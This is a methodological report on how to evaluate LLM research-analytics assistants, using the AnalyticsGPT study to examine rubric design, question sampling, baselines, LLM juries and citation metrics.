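# Evaluating LLM research-analytics assistants with expert and LLM-judge rubrics: what the scores can and cannot establish

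## What these assistants do and how one of them was evaluated

A research-analytics assistant is a system in which a language model queries a research database and writes an answer about authors, institutions, topics or citation measures. People use one to answer questions about research itself rather than its subject matter, such as who the most cited neuroscientists at Oxford are or how the University of Tokyo's output in physics compares with Cambridge's. These questions are called scientometric, after scientometrics, the quantitative study of publications, citations and collaboration. University rankings depend heavily on research output, and research offices use similar figures to judge departments, look for partners and decide where money goes.

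Getting those figures has usually required someone who knows the database well. *SciSciGPT* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of mapping which Ivy League universities publish together. A researcher has to pull the papers of all eight universities, keep those with authors at two or more of them, count the joint papers for each pair and draw the network, which can take hours. The paper's prototype does this from a two-sentence request. Commercial products have followed. Clarivate's *Announcing the global launch of Web of Science Research Intelligence* introduces an assistant that runs on the company's citation data, and *Digital Science announces Dimensions Research Strategy* (Ellis, 2026) describes a forthcoming competitor.

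### From question to database to answer

A language model that relies only on its training data is a poor source for research analytics. The data stop at some date while citation counts keep changing, and the model may invent a reference when it lacks one. Research-analytics assistants therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first fetches records from a database and the model then writes its answer from them.

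Fetching the data is harder than an ordinary document search. The assistant has to translate "physics" into the database's subject code and a name into one particular person's identifier. It then has to filter by year, choose a measure, and often rank or sum over thousands of papers. Any of these steps can go wrong without any obvious sign, and the resulting answer can be fluent and well laid out but wrong. For example, one of the experts who tried SciSciGPT found queries with an unnecessary limit on the number of rows, which led the system to analyse part of the data as though it were the whole.

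### Why there is no single answer key

Some scientometric questions do have an answer key. *DBLP-QuAD* (Banerjee, Awale and colleagues, 2023) pairs each of 10,000 questions about DBLP, a computer science bibliography, with a formal query that retrieves the answer. If the question is what year a paper came out, a program can run the query and check the reply against the result.

That key is valid only within DBLP, though. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, draws its sample from OpenAlex, a catalogue covering all fields, and acknowledges that specialist databases such as PubMed in medicine and ERIC in education index their own fields more thoroughly. Counts of the same author's medical papers in PubMed and OpenAlex may well differ, even when both databases are working properly. Shao and colleagues encountered this kind of mismatch when they gave SciSciGPT a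 published figure on team size and told it to redo the analysis. The system used more than nine million papers and reproduced the original pattern, in which larger teams receive more citations but produce less disruptive work (work that displaces the papers before it). The individual data points did not match because the two databases cover different years and countries, so someone marking against the original numbers would have failed the answer even though it got the finding right.

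Ambiguous wording causes as much trouble as data. "Most cited" could mean total citations or citations per paper, over a career or over five years. Many real requests are even less specific. One user wanted to know which scholarly contributions to the UN Sustainable Development Goals to present at a school's sustainable energy day. The assistant replied with a table of five goals, with the number of papers and citations for each, and a list of four "notable authors". The first author listed had 152 papers with an average field-weighted citation impact of 0.43, meaning they received less than half as many citations as comparable papers. The answer contains plenty of data, but whether it helps someone planning a school event is a matter of judgement that a query can't settle.

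When evaluators cannot mark answers right or wrong, they grade them with a rubric, a written scoring guide that names the criteria and describes each score level, here from 1 to 5. Some scores come from a subject-matter expert, who has professional knowledge of the domain. Others come from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score another system's answer. Evaluators usually also score a baseline, a simpler system to compare with the tool, because a mean of 4.4 is hard to interpret by itself.

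Scores of this kind need reliability and measurement validity. They are reliable if an answer that got a 4 would get a 4 again from other raters, or from the same raters a month later. They have measurement validity if they mean what their users take them to mean. Even perfectly reliable scores can lack measurement validity. If two raters both like long answers, their coverage scores will agree but will measure length instead of coverage.

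Other developers have also relied on people's opinions of their assistants' output. Shao and colleagues had three postdoctoral researchers rate, on a five-point scale, work by SciSciGPT and by three human researchers, who could use general-purpose AI tools. SciSciGPT averaged 4.3 for overall effectiveness and the humans between 3.5 and 3.8, a result that Shao and colleagues call exploratory. The developers of *ACLBot* (2026), an assistant for the research literature on language processing, collected researchers' feedback on its accuracy, informativeness and usefulness. The evaluation of AnalyticsGPT is a better worked example than either, mainly because its developers published the full rubric, the agreement between raters and the results of their significance tests, which let readers check the evaluation.

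### The AnalyticsGPT system

*AnalyticsGPT* (Ly, Cheirmpos and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant of the same name from Elsevier, a scientific publisher that sells a citation database and a separate research-analytics platform. Customers with an analytics question used to follow a link from the database to the platform, where they had to log in again and use an unfamiliar interface, and new users often gave up. The assistant lets them type the question into the database and fetches the figures from the platform.

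The assistant begins by planning. A first model call picks out the named entities in the question and drafts an outline of what to look up, and a search service matches each name to its identifier. For the comparison of Tokyo and Cambridge, the entities would be two universities and a subject area. A second call turns the outline into a list of retrieval steps, each with its tool, its settings and any earlier step it depends on.

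Once the list is made, the system retrieves data with two search tools. One returns articles, and the other returns the top authors, institutions or other entities among a filtered set of articles, along with their metrics. Steps that do not depend on each other run at the same time, as the lookups for the two universities could. When a step needs an earlier result, a model fills in the missing setting once that result arrives. For example, the system must identify a person's most frequent co-author before it can search for that co-author's recent papers. Rule-based code assembles the database queries from the settings, because the model occasionally made syntax errors when it wrote them itself in early trials.

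One more model call writes the answer. The prompt instructs the model to summarize the retrieved data with references, headings and tables, and not to fill gaps from its own knowledge. Another module can add charts.

### The evaluation and its results

As a baseline, Ly and colleagues built a stripped-down version that chooses its search tools directly from the question, retrieves data and writes a summary. It has no planning stage and lacks the rule-based code that assembles queries, so the two systems differ in more than one way.

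Both answered the same 84 questions. Real users had asked 34 of them during rounds of testing, and these tended to be strategic and conversational. The other 50 came from DBLP-QuAD, ten from each of five question types. The answer keys for those 50 are drawn from DBLP, while AnalyticsGPT searches Elsevier's own platform. Ly and colleagues scored the answers to all 84 questions by rubric.

The rubric has four criteria. Coverage is how fully an answer addresses every part of the question. Coherence is how well organised, formatted and readable the answer is. Verifiability is how far a reader can trace its claims to references or retrieved data. Claim validity is whether the claims follow from the retrieved data. Ly and colleagues call this last criterion "validity", but this report uses the longer name to distinguish it from measurement validity, which is a property of scores.

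Two experts from a team of specialists applied the rubric. They had evaluated other language-model tools at the company and knew the product ecosystem around AnalyticsGPT. They saw the answers in identical format, labelled "Method A" and "Method B". Ly and colleagues also used an LLM jury, which merges the scores of several LLM judges into one. The judges were GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each gave a score and a confidence rating. The score with the highest average confidence became the jury's score, and a majority vote broke ties.

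The headline results combine the experts' scores with the jury's. The figures after the ± signs give the spread of the scores.

| Criterion | Baseline | AnalyticsGPT | Gap | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4.06 ± 1.13 | 4.40 ± 0.95 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Coherence | 4.38 ± 1.00 | 4.59 ± 0.66 | 0.21 | No |
| Verifiability | 4.07 ± 1.01 | 4.25 ± 0.70 | 0.18 | No |
| Claim validity | 4.19 ± 1.15 | 4.56 ± 0.75 | 0.37 | Yes |

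AnalyticsGPT scores higher than the baseline in every row, but only the gaps in coverage and claim validity are statistically significant, according to the tests in the paper's appendix. Every gap is smaller than 0.4 points. The baseline already averages above 4 on every criterion, which left little room for improvement. Ly and colleagues also point to the tool's greater consistency, and its scores do have a smaller spread on all four criteria. That may be partly because scores near the maximum of 5 have less room to vary.

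They took some measurements that did not depend on the rubric. They checked by hand the data each system retrieved and found critical errors on five of the 84 questions for the baseline, four of them from real users, and on one for AnalyticsGPT. This is the closest the evaluation comes to marking anything right or wrong, but the check is narrow. An error counted as critical only if the system retrieved no data when a correct query would have found some, so retrieving the wrong data did not count. The claim validity score might also miss wrong data, because raters judge claims against whatever data the system retrieved.

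AnalyticsGPT was also slower. Its calls to outside services took an average of 20.9 seconds per question, nearly 50% longer than the baseline's 14.2. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's introduction that the tool wins "without sacrificing speed". The extra six or seven seconds are a drawback, though they may not bother anyone who would otherwise have had to log in to a second product.

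### The conclusion and its admitted limits

Ly and colleagues conclude that the combined scores suggest a consistent improvement over the baseline in coverage and claim validity, on both users' questions and synthetic ones. This conclusion matches their significance tests and is narrower than a claim that AnalyticsGPT gives better answers in general. They credit the improvement to the planning stage and the guided construction of queries, which they say retrieve more complete and relevant data. They also report that early user feedback showed people needed markedly less time to reach an insight, but they give no figures.

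Ly and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The jury scored more leniently than the experts and agreed poorly with them. They attribute this to a detailed rubric designed around expert knowledge and manual checks. They call the question set modest and want more rigorous testing before anyone assumes that the tool has eliminated the baseline's errors. They did not remove the planning modules one at a time to see what each contributes, or study how well the tool supports actual decisions. Both systems sometimes invented links to articles and tended to drop words such as "emerging" that should have changed the years searched.

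One limit has grown since the work was done. GPT-4o handled the detailed planning and GPT-4o Mini everything else, and the jurors are of similar age. By December 2026 all of these models are old, and current ones would probably change the scores of the tool, of the baseline and of the judges. The table is therefore a poor guide to how good research-analytics assistants are now. Its lessons are about method. A team that puts newer models through the same procedure faces the same decisions, and anyone reading the results has the same things to ask, roughly in the order in which the evaluators had to decide them:

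1. Who wrote the questions, and do they resemble what users ask? Does the baseline differ from the tool only in the part that gets the credit?
2. Does each score level describe something a rater can check, and do the four criteria pick out four different qualities?
3. Would two other experts have given the same scores?
4. Do the LLM judges respond to what the experts respond to, or do they mostly hand out high marks?
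5. What does an average of expert and jury scores stand for when the experts and the jury disagree?
6. How far would the means move with a different 84 questions?
7. Did the significance tests allow for the fact that both systems answered the same questions, and that each answer received several scores?
8. Could the raters' errors have favoured one system? AnalyticsGPT's answers were somewhat longer, for instance, at 681 tokens (the word fragments that models process) against 624.
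9. Do people who receive the higher-scored answers decide any better, or any faster?

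## Choosing the questions and the baseline

AnalyticsGPT's coverage score of 4.40 is an average over 84 questions, and it applies to other questions only so far as the 84 resemble them. The US standards agency NIST, in its *New Report* of February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy, because a claim about the population has to allow for chance in which questions were included.

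Statistical methods can account for luck in which questions were sampled, but they can't correct for sampling from the wrong population. AnalyticsGPT is built into a citation database, so the relevant population is the questions customers type there. The evaluators got their questions from two other sources.

### What went into the 84 questions

The 34 user questions came from closed testing, in which a restricted group had early access to the system. They are the closest in the set to real use, although people trying a new tool may ask questions to test what it can do rather than to find out what they need to know.

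The other 50 questions, from DBLP-QuAD, are further from what customers would ask. Banerjee and colleagues built the dataset from 98 hand-written templates, each pairing a database query with four to seven wordings of a question. A program then filled in names, titles and dates. This can produce questions such as "Marco D. Santambrogio and Durelli, G. have which primary affiliations?", which is precise but which few customers would type. The program also discarded any question whose query returned nothing, so every question has an answer. Because DBLP then treated only people and publications as entities, the questions are mostly about who wrote what, when and where in computer science. They rarely cover institutions, subject areas or citation measures, which are central to an analytics platform. A successor dataset, *DBLP QuAD 2.0*, adds venues, research streams and citation links.

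Ly and colleagues sampled equal numbers of questions from five of DBLP-QuAD's ten types: single facts, multiple facts, two requests about one subject, one request about several subjects, and comparisons or superlatives. This gives each type equal weight, however often users ask it. The sample omits the other five types, including counting questions. That omission is odd for an analytics tool, though some of the users' questions may cover the missing types.

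The evaluators also deliberately overrepresented simple fact questions, because users tended to ask harder ones and the set needed enough basic cases. This is a sensible way to check that the system can still do easy lookups. But if both systems do well on easy questions, adding more of them raises both averages and shrinks the gap. The results show some sign of this. AnalyticsGPT's advantage in coverage was notable on single-intent questions, all of which came from users, and most of the baseline's critical retrieval errors were also on users' questions. The published gap may therefore understate what customers would see, provided that they ask questions like the testers'.

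Finally, Ly and colleagues left out templates that did not fit their system because the two databases represent things differently. They do not say how many, but the number could be large, since AnalyticsGPT does not support naming an article directly and 48 of the 98 templates centre on publications. The mean of 4.40 therefore covers only questions that the system was built to accept. The baseline uses the same database and would presumably have struggled with the excluded questions too, so the exclusion probably affects the gap between the two systems less than the level of their scores.

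### How reweighting changes the gap

Suppose an evaluator sorts the questions into three types and finds the following scores. The numbers are invented.

| Question type | Baseline | Tool | Gap | Share of test set | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 4.8 | 4.6 | −0.2 | 50% | 20% |
| Comparison | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 30% | 30% |
| Open-ended request | 3.4 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 50% |

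The overall gap is the sum of each question type's gap multiplied by its share of the questions. On the test set this is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.15. With the shares found in real use it is 0.2 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45. The gap triples even though the systems and the scores for each question type are the same. At an institution where 85% of requests are lookups, 10% are comparisons and 5% are open-ended, the gap is −0.10, so the baseline scores higher.

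Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a limit on how much the gap between systems can shift when the mix of question difficulties changes. They place every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. The gap on the test set can differ from the gap under the intended mix by at most L × W. L is the steepest rate at which the gap changes along the scale. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance that questions would have to move along the scale to turn one mix into the other.

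In the example, lookups are at 0, comparisons at 0.5 and open-ended requests at 1. The gap grows by one point from 0 to 1, so L is 1. Matching the real mix requires moving 30% of the test questions from 0 to 1, so W is 0.3. The limit is therefore 0.3, which equals the change in the gap. When the true gap is larger than the limit, the test set can't put the two systems in the wrong order.

A mismatched question set does little harm if the tool's advantage is about the same on every type of question, but a lot of harm if the advantage is concentrated in one type. AnalyticsGPT's coverage results look more like the second case.

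One remedy is to weight each question type by how often people ask it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends taking the weights from usage logs or similar records. In the base case of its theoretical model, the average uncertainty users face in the system's answers is twice what an evenly weighted benchmark would suggest. This is because the areas where the system is least reliable are also the largest, so users' questions fall in them more often.

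Reweighting requires labeling the logged questions and the test questions by the same scheme. Grammatical form, roughly the scheme Ly and colleagues used, may miss what makes a request hard. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels each of its 101 research prompts by the breadth of topics, the number of dependent reasoning steps and how much the prompt leaves unspecified. The last label would separate the request about a school's sustainable energy day from a request to list someone's co-authors.

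Reweighting can make the average depend heavily on a few questions. In the example, a fifth of the questions carry half the weight in the reweighted average, so a few unusual ones among them could change it substantially. Reweighting also can't correct for a type of question that is missing from the test set. If an evaluator knows the real shares in advance, collecting questions in those proportions works better than reweighting.

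### Where the questions can come from

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve benchmarks for systems that write research reports. Only two take their queries from real users. Experts wrote the questions or topics for another two and curated them for four others. Three use synthetic queries, and one builds its tasks from the abstracts of papers.

Real queries preserve the vagueness of users' own wording, and a random sample of them also reflects how often users ask each kind of question. Collecting them requires a product that people already use and permission to reuse what they typed. The queries may also be skewed by what users expect the product to do well, since people stop asking for things that never work.

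Having experts write the questions allows more control over difficulty and variety. Sharma and colleagues started from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming sessions, and three people worked on each prompt in turn. The prompts are spread fairly evenly over nine domains, which helps in finding weaknesses but is little help in estimating how often users would run into them. If experts choose from existing questions instead, more of the original wording survives, but they may discard the muddled requests that a deployed assistant must handle.

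Synthetic questions are attractive mainly because they take less human work. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate both the queries and the scoring criteria from networks of linked Wikipedia articles, producing 144 tasks with 44,102 criteria. Sharma and colleagues needed more than 2,800 hours of human work for their 101 prompts and about 2,600 criteria. The *DRBench Pro* tasks cover a selection of Wikipedia topics, with six tasks for each of 24 domains, but they don't represent any particular group of users.

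Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared synthetic and real questions for a chatbot serving students at a Warsaw university faculty. They generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents and collected 322 real ones by asking students what they had recently needed to know. The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words and the real ones 6.8. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) also finds that real search queries are shorter than generated ones. Class schedules accounted for 27% of the students' questions but only 8.3% of the synthetic ones. Almost half of the students' questions could not be matched to any single source page, often because they needed live or personal information, whereas every synthetic question had a source because it was generated from one.

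Kucia and Gawlik then compared three retrieval set-ups by how often the right page appeared among the top five results. On synthetic questions, the most elaborate set-up scored 90%, against 85% and 82% for the other two. On the real questions that had a source page, all three scored between 53% and 55%. A team that relied on the synthetic set would have chosen a system eight times slower than the fastest one, for little or no improvement on real questions. The study covered only one chatbot, and the students were recalling questions for a survey rather than typing them into the product. Even so, the result is a good reason not to choose between systems on generated questions alone.

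Synthetic questions may be adequate for some criteria and useless for others. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compares how human and synthetic question sets rank different retrieval settings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.67 for a measure of similarity to the reference answer, but only 0.08 for a measure of whether the most relevant passages came first. An evaluator can't tell which criteria synthetic questions are adequate for without some real questions to compare.

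For a research-analytics assistant, it is probably best to base the headline result on user questions and report template questions separately, as a check on breadth. Ly and colleagues break their scores down by question form. They could also have reported separate averages for the 34 user questions and the 50 synthetic ones without collecting new data.

### What the baseline left out

The gap in scores also depends on the choice of baseline. The AnalyticsGPT baseline lacks both the planning stage and the rule-based code for database queries, so the gap can't be attributed to planning alone. The baseline made its critical errors when generating those queries, for example by confusing topic identifiers with subject-area identifiers. Better query-building might have prevented some of these errors without any planning.

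The third difference is in the models used. Only the detailed planner used GPT-4o, so the baseline, which has no such planner, ran entirely on the smaller GPT-4o Mini. Some of the gap may come from the stronger model. The evaluation can't separate the effects of the three differences.

An ablation study could show how much each component contributes. The evaluator removes one part of the full system, holds everything else fixed and runs the same questions again. For AnalyticsGPT, one version would remove planning, and another would remove the query builder, so that the model writes its own queries. A third would keep every component but run the planner on GPT-4o Mini.

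Removing parts one at a time can still mislead when their jobs overlap. Suppose the full system averages 4.5, drops to 4.4 without either planning or the query builder alone, and drops to 4.0 without both. The single removals suggest that each part adds only 0.1, but together they add 0.5 because each can make up for the loss of the other. Testing all four combinations would reveal this, but each new version adds 84 answers to grade, or 168 gradings if two experts score every answer.

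### Other baselines and what they would show

Removing components from a tool shows why it works. A buyer or product manager may care more about whether the tool beats the alternatives, and comparing it with each alternative answers a different question.

| Comparison | What the gap would show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Full system with one part removed | What that part adds to the rest | Every version needs a new round of scoring |
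| Strong general assistant with the same database tools | Whether a purpose-built workflow beats a capable model that plans for itself | The result dates quickly as models improve |
| Existing product | Whether customers are better off than before | The product may not give a written answer that fits the rubric |
| Expert working unaided | How close the tool comes to professional work | Experts are slow, expensive and differ from one another |
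| Simple pipeline | Whether the extra machinery is worth having | It can't show which part of the machinery helped |

The most important omission from the AnalyticsGPT evaluation is a comparison with a general assistant. In *AstaBench*, a suite of research tasks for AI agents, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) explain that agents must be compared using the same tools, because otherwise one may win through better abilities or merely through access to a better source of information. Huang and colleagues' results give an idea of the size of this effect. One model, Qwen3.8 Max, scored 36.5% with its provider's own web search and 47.9% in a research framework with a fixed copy of Wikipedia and a standard workflow.

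Bragg and colleagues' general-purpose baseline is ReAct, a simple loop in which a model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. On long-form questions about the literature, several commercial research tools did no better than the best ReAct agent. Across the whole suite, the specialised agent Asta v0 scored 53.0% against 44.0% for ReAct running on GPT-5, but Asta v0 also used its own custom tools, so the same objection applies to its lead as to AnalyticsGPT's. Several of the specialised agents got worse when switched to GPT-5, while ReAct improved. Bragg and colleagues suggest that application-specific workflows may be losing their value. This is a serious possibility for AnalyticsGPT, whose planning stages were designed around GPT-4o. Comparing AnalyticsGPT with a current model in a plain loop would test it.

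An unaided expert provides a different kind of reference point, as the AI-assisted researchers did in the evaluation of SciSciGPT. A rubric score of 4.4 from a tool that answers in about a minute is impressive if an analyst with an afternoon and database access averages 4.3, but less so if the analyst averages 4.9. Because one analyst may be unusually good or bad, the comparison needs several.

A simple baseline is still worth including because it is easy to run and reproduce, and it can show that a test is too easy. Kucia and Gawlik calculated that always returning the five most requested pages, whatever the student asked, would find the right page for 54.5% of the real questions, the same share as their best retrieval system. Simple systems can also be strong competitors. Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScholar-Bench*, built a basic open-source pipeline for writing literature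 reviews and found it competitive with commercial systems on most measures, and well ahead of OpenAI's research agent on verifiability. Ly and colleagues were right to include a stripped-down version of their system, but if they had also tested a general assistant, they could have said whether their design was worth building.

### Fixing the test set and reporting what was left out

Developers improve a system by looking at its failures. If those failures come from the test questions, the final score partly measures how well the developers fixed those particular cases. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, calls using test questions for development "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in getting the best out of a model.

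One recommendation is to divide the questions into three sets: a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% kept unseen for the final result. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and a set of 84 would leave between 17 and 25 test questions, which is too few to be much use. A small team would do better to tune on old questions and collect new ones for the test. ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark that Hwang and colleagues study, has 100 real queries for development and another 100 for testing.

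Template questions need more care, because two questions from the same template are nearly identical except for the names. Banerjee and colleagues kept 20 templates out of the DBLP-QuAD training data so that a system could not succeed on the test just by having seen the pattern before. An evaluator who tunes on DBLP-QuAD should also split the questions by template.

Ly and colleagues do not say whether the 34 questions from user testing also guided development. They did define the system's scope from questions that users had attempted in an earlier, conceptual phase. If they later fixed problems that the 34 questions revealed, AnalyticsGPT had an advantage over the baseline on those questions. Tuning effort can favour the tool even when the test questions played no part in development, since developers spend months on their own system and perhaps a few days on its rival. An evaluator should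 record how much work went into each, along with the settings that were tried and discarded. Preregistration, which means writing down the questions, the baseline and the planned comparisons before seeing any results, makes it harder to choose the most flattering ones afterwards.

The record should also include every question that the evaluators dropped, with the reason. For example, Patel and colleagues state that they used only papers accepted at conferences, with a usable bibliography and a related-work section of no more than 1,000 words, so readers can see that their 63 tasks do not cover papers with very long literature reviews.

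Excluding questions that a product can't handle can hide the failures users notice most. Suppose customers ask 100 questions, and the system can't handle 20 of them but averages 4.5 on the rest. If the evaluator gives each unsupported question the lowest score of 1, the average falls to 3.8. That may be too harsh on a system that says plainly what it can't do, so a better report would give both the 4.5 average and the 80% coverage, and separately score how the system responded to the other 20 questions.

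## Writing the rubric for coverage, coherence, verifiability and validity

Once a team has answers to score, it has to decide what a 3 or a 5 will mean. The AnalyticsGPT rubric describes five levels for each criterion. In paraphrase, they are:

| Score | Coverage | Coherence | Verifiability | Claim validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores a key part of the question | No logical structure; formatting missing or unsuitable | No references | Main claims ignore the data or completely misread them |
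| 2 | Says too little about some parts | Somewhat logical and readable; unsuitable formatting | Few references; most claims lack support | Some claims rest on a partial misreading |
| 3 | Addresses every part to some degree but misses nuances | Logical and readable; flawed formatting, such as vague headings or misused tables | Inconsistent references; some claims lack support | Main claims connect to the data, but some of the analysis is illogical |
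| 4 | Addresses every part and turns ambiguous requests into ones the system can handle | Logical and readable; effective formatting | References in most places that need them; the data support most claims | Most claims follow from the data; some useful data are missing |
| 5 | All of level 4, plus further relevant insights, suggestions or analysis | Ideal structure: insights, then data and analysis, then conclusions and references | References everywhere they are relevant; the data support every claim | Every claim reads the data correctly; the answer uses all the relevant data |

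A level is easy to apply when two raters who choose it can point to the same feature of the answer. Many of these levels describe two features at once, and a few describe something the answer doesn't show. Each criterion has an alternative that relies more on counting, though counting has its own problems.

### Coverage

Coverage should measure completeness, and the lower levels mostly do. But Level 4 depends on how the system translated an ambiguous question into "data requests compatible with the system", and a rater who reads only the finished answer has to guess how it did so. The wording also describes the job of AnalyticsGPT's planning stage, a stage the baseline lacks.

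Level 5 rewards "above and beyond" coverage. One of the paper's sample questions asks for M. Schreuder's most frequent co-author and the number of papers they wrote together. A reply with the right name and number is complete but can score at most 4, while one that adds an unrequested table of five other co-authors can score 5. Ly and colleagues point out that AnalyticsGPT can fetch supporting data beyond what a question asks for, such as recent publications or citation counts, and that this can raise its coverage score. Some of its 0.34-point lead in coverage may therefore come from extra material, but the published results don't show how much.

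The countable alternative is answer recall, the share of required points that an answer contains. If an answer makes four of a question's five required points, its recall is 80%, whatever else it includes. Measuring recall requires a list of these points. Hwang and colleagues had a language model draft the list for their benchmark of research questions. Patel and colleagues extracted essential facts, which they call nuggets, from a human expert's text on the same subject. Sharma and colleagues had experts write every item by hand.

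A rubric that lists only what the user explicitly asked for will overstate the system's performance. Someone who compares Tokyo's physics output with Cambridge's, for example, would expect the figures to cover the same years, even if they don't say so. Sharma and colleagues include such implicit requirements in their rubrics. When they tested three commercial research agents, implicit requirements and the synthesis of information together accounted for 45–50% of the failures, while the agents did much better on explicit requests.

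Unlike a strict word limit, recall rewards a system for including everything it finds. Hwang and colleagues therefore pair it with answer relevance, the share of paragraphs that directly address the question. They added this measure after noticing that research systems strayed off topic more often than they invented facts. Padding lowers this score. If four out of ten paragraphs don't directly address the question, relevance is 60%.

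Some extras are valuable. A warning that a database profile may merge two people with the same name, for example, could save the user from a serious mistake. Sharma and colleagues account for such extras by giving each rubric item a weight between −5 and 5. Mandatory items have weights of 4 or 5, optional ones have 1 to 3, and negative weights penalise errors and irrelevance. An evaluator can then see whether an answer lacks something essential or something optional, which is hard to tell from the AnalyticsGPT levels.

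Answer recall is hard to measure when a request is vague. Two experts asked to list the required points for a school's sustainable energy day would probably write different lists. Experts still have to judge which points are required, but they do so before anyone sees the answers, when colleagues can challenge their choices, and the same list applies to both systems.

### Coherence

The coherence scale combines two qualities in one score, the order of the ideas and the formatting. An answer with three clear paragraphs but no headings or tables fits level 4 for its logic, but absent formatting is part of the description of level 1. Another answer might have excellent headings but a conclusion that contradicts its own table. Each rater has to decide alone which quality matters more, and raters may decide differently.

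Level 5 also prescribes a sequence that suits a report better than a reply. At least 20 of the 84 questions asked for one or more facts. A request to list someone's co-authors is best answered with a list, and an introduction with "high-level insights" would only delay it. Because the sequence ends with references, an answer without them can lose points both here and under verifiability.

Splitting the score is the simplest repair. In an additional exercise, Hwang and colleagues had experts rate organisation and flow separately. An evaluator can go further and turn the formatting half into yes/no items:

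- Does the opening address the question?
- Does each heading describe what follows it?
- Does each table add something that the text doesn't already contain?
- Do the conclusions agree with the figures?

An answer could pass all four and still be tedious to read. Patel and colleagues avoid defining coherence by having an LLM judge compare each system's text with a human expert's, in both orders so that position doesn't decide the result. They report how often the system wins. This works when a good human text exists, but customers' analytics questions rarely have one. Of the four criteria, coherence is probably the best suited to an ordinary rating scale, as long as formatting is scored separately.

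AnalyticsGPT and its baseline share parts of the stage that writes the answer, which may explain why the gap in coherence was small. This overlap also means that the coherence criterion had little to do with planning, where the two systems differed.

### Verifiability

The rubric gives one score for both whether an answer has references and whether those references support its claims. If an answer has a link after every claim but a third of the links lead to unrelated papers, a rater who only checks that the links are there will give it a 5, while a rater who opens them will give it a 4 at most.

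AnalyticsGPT and the baseline invented links, in some cases even though the system had retrieved the article's correct identifier. Ly and colleagues say that invented links hurt verifiability scores, so the raters evidently noticed some of them. But the rubric doesn't cover invented links at any level, and it gives no guidance on whether one invented link is worse than one missing reference.

Citation precision and citation recall separate the two qualities. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they accompany. Citation recall is the share of claims that have full support from their citations. Suppose an answer makes ten claims:

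- Four claims have no citation.
- Four have one citation each. Three of these citations support their claims fully, and the other is an invented link.
- Two have two citations each. In both cases one source supports the claim fully and the other is irrelevant.

The answer has eight citations, five of which support their claims, so precision is 62.5%. Five of the ten claims have full support, so recall is 50%. If the system deleted its three bad citations, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%. A system that cited one claim correctly and left the other nine uncited would also have 100% precision, but its recall would be 10%.

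The share of claims counted as supported depends heavily on the denominator. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how research agents revise their reports, calculates supported claims as a share of claims with at least one link and as a share of all claims. In the example, these figures are 83% (5/6) and 50%. If a developer publishes only the 83%, the figure is accurate, but readers may think the answer is much better sourced than it is. Evaluators also need a rule for partial support. Hwang and colleagues count it towards precision but not recall.

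Software can handle the easiest part of the check, which is whether the links work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 53,090 links from ten models and agents. Depending on the system, 5–18% of links did not open. The researchers classed a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no record of it. By that measure, 3–13% of a system's links were invented. The method still applies, though the rates are probably out of date because the systems are from 2024 and 2025. In a further experiment, three models reduced their broken links to under 1% when they could call a link checker while writing.

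A working link shows only that a page exists, so someone still has to read the source to check the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that the 14 models it evaluated consistently linked to working, relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three dimensions it measured.

If a research-analytics assistant reports that a field has 1,102 papers, there is no paper to cite for the figure, because the database computed it. Most work on citations doesn't consider this problem. To check the number, a reader needs the name of the database, the filters, the years and the date of the search. A link to the field's page may show a different count a month later. A rubric for these assistants should therefore include an item such as "each calculated figure comes with enough detail to reproduce it". Under the AnalyticsGPT levels, an answer could score 5 without meeting that condition.

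### Claim validity

A high score for claim validity doesn't mean that an answer is true.

Suppose the system uses the identifier for a narrow topic instead of the one for physics as a whole, much as the baseline sometimes did. The database returns figures for Tokyo and Cambridge on the narrow topic, and the model copies them accurately into a table headed "Physics". A rater who has only the retrieved figures would have reason to give a 5, even though the user would receive the wrong comparison. Similarly, if the system drops the word "emerging" from a question and retrieves papers from every year, a faithful summary of them can still earn full marks. Conversely, a model that ignores bad data and supplies the right figure from memory should score poorly.

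The levels also overlap with other criteria. Level 4 describes an answer that omits some useful data, so an answer can lose a point for an omission here as well as under coverage. The upper levels of verifiability require the data to support the claims, which is most of what claim validity measures. The wording therefore produces some correlation between the four scores, in addition to any that arises because raters let one impression influence the rest. The annotation guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) separate their criteria more clearly. Annotators judge whether a sentence is faithful to the material that the report's writer received and whether its citations are correct, and a sentence can pass either test while failing the other.

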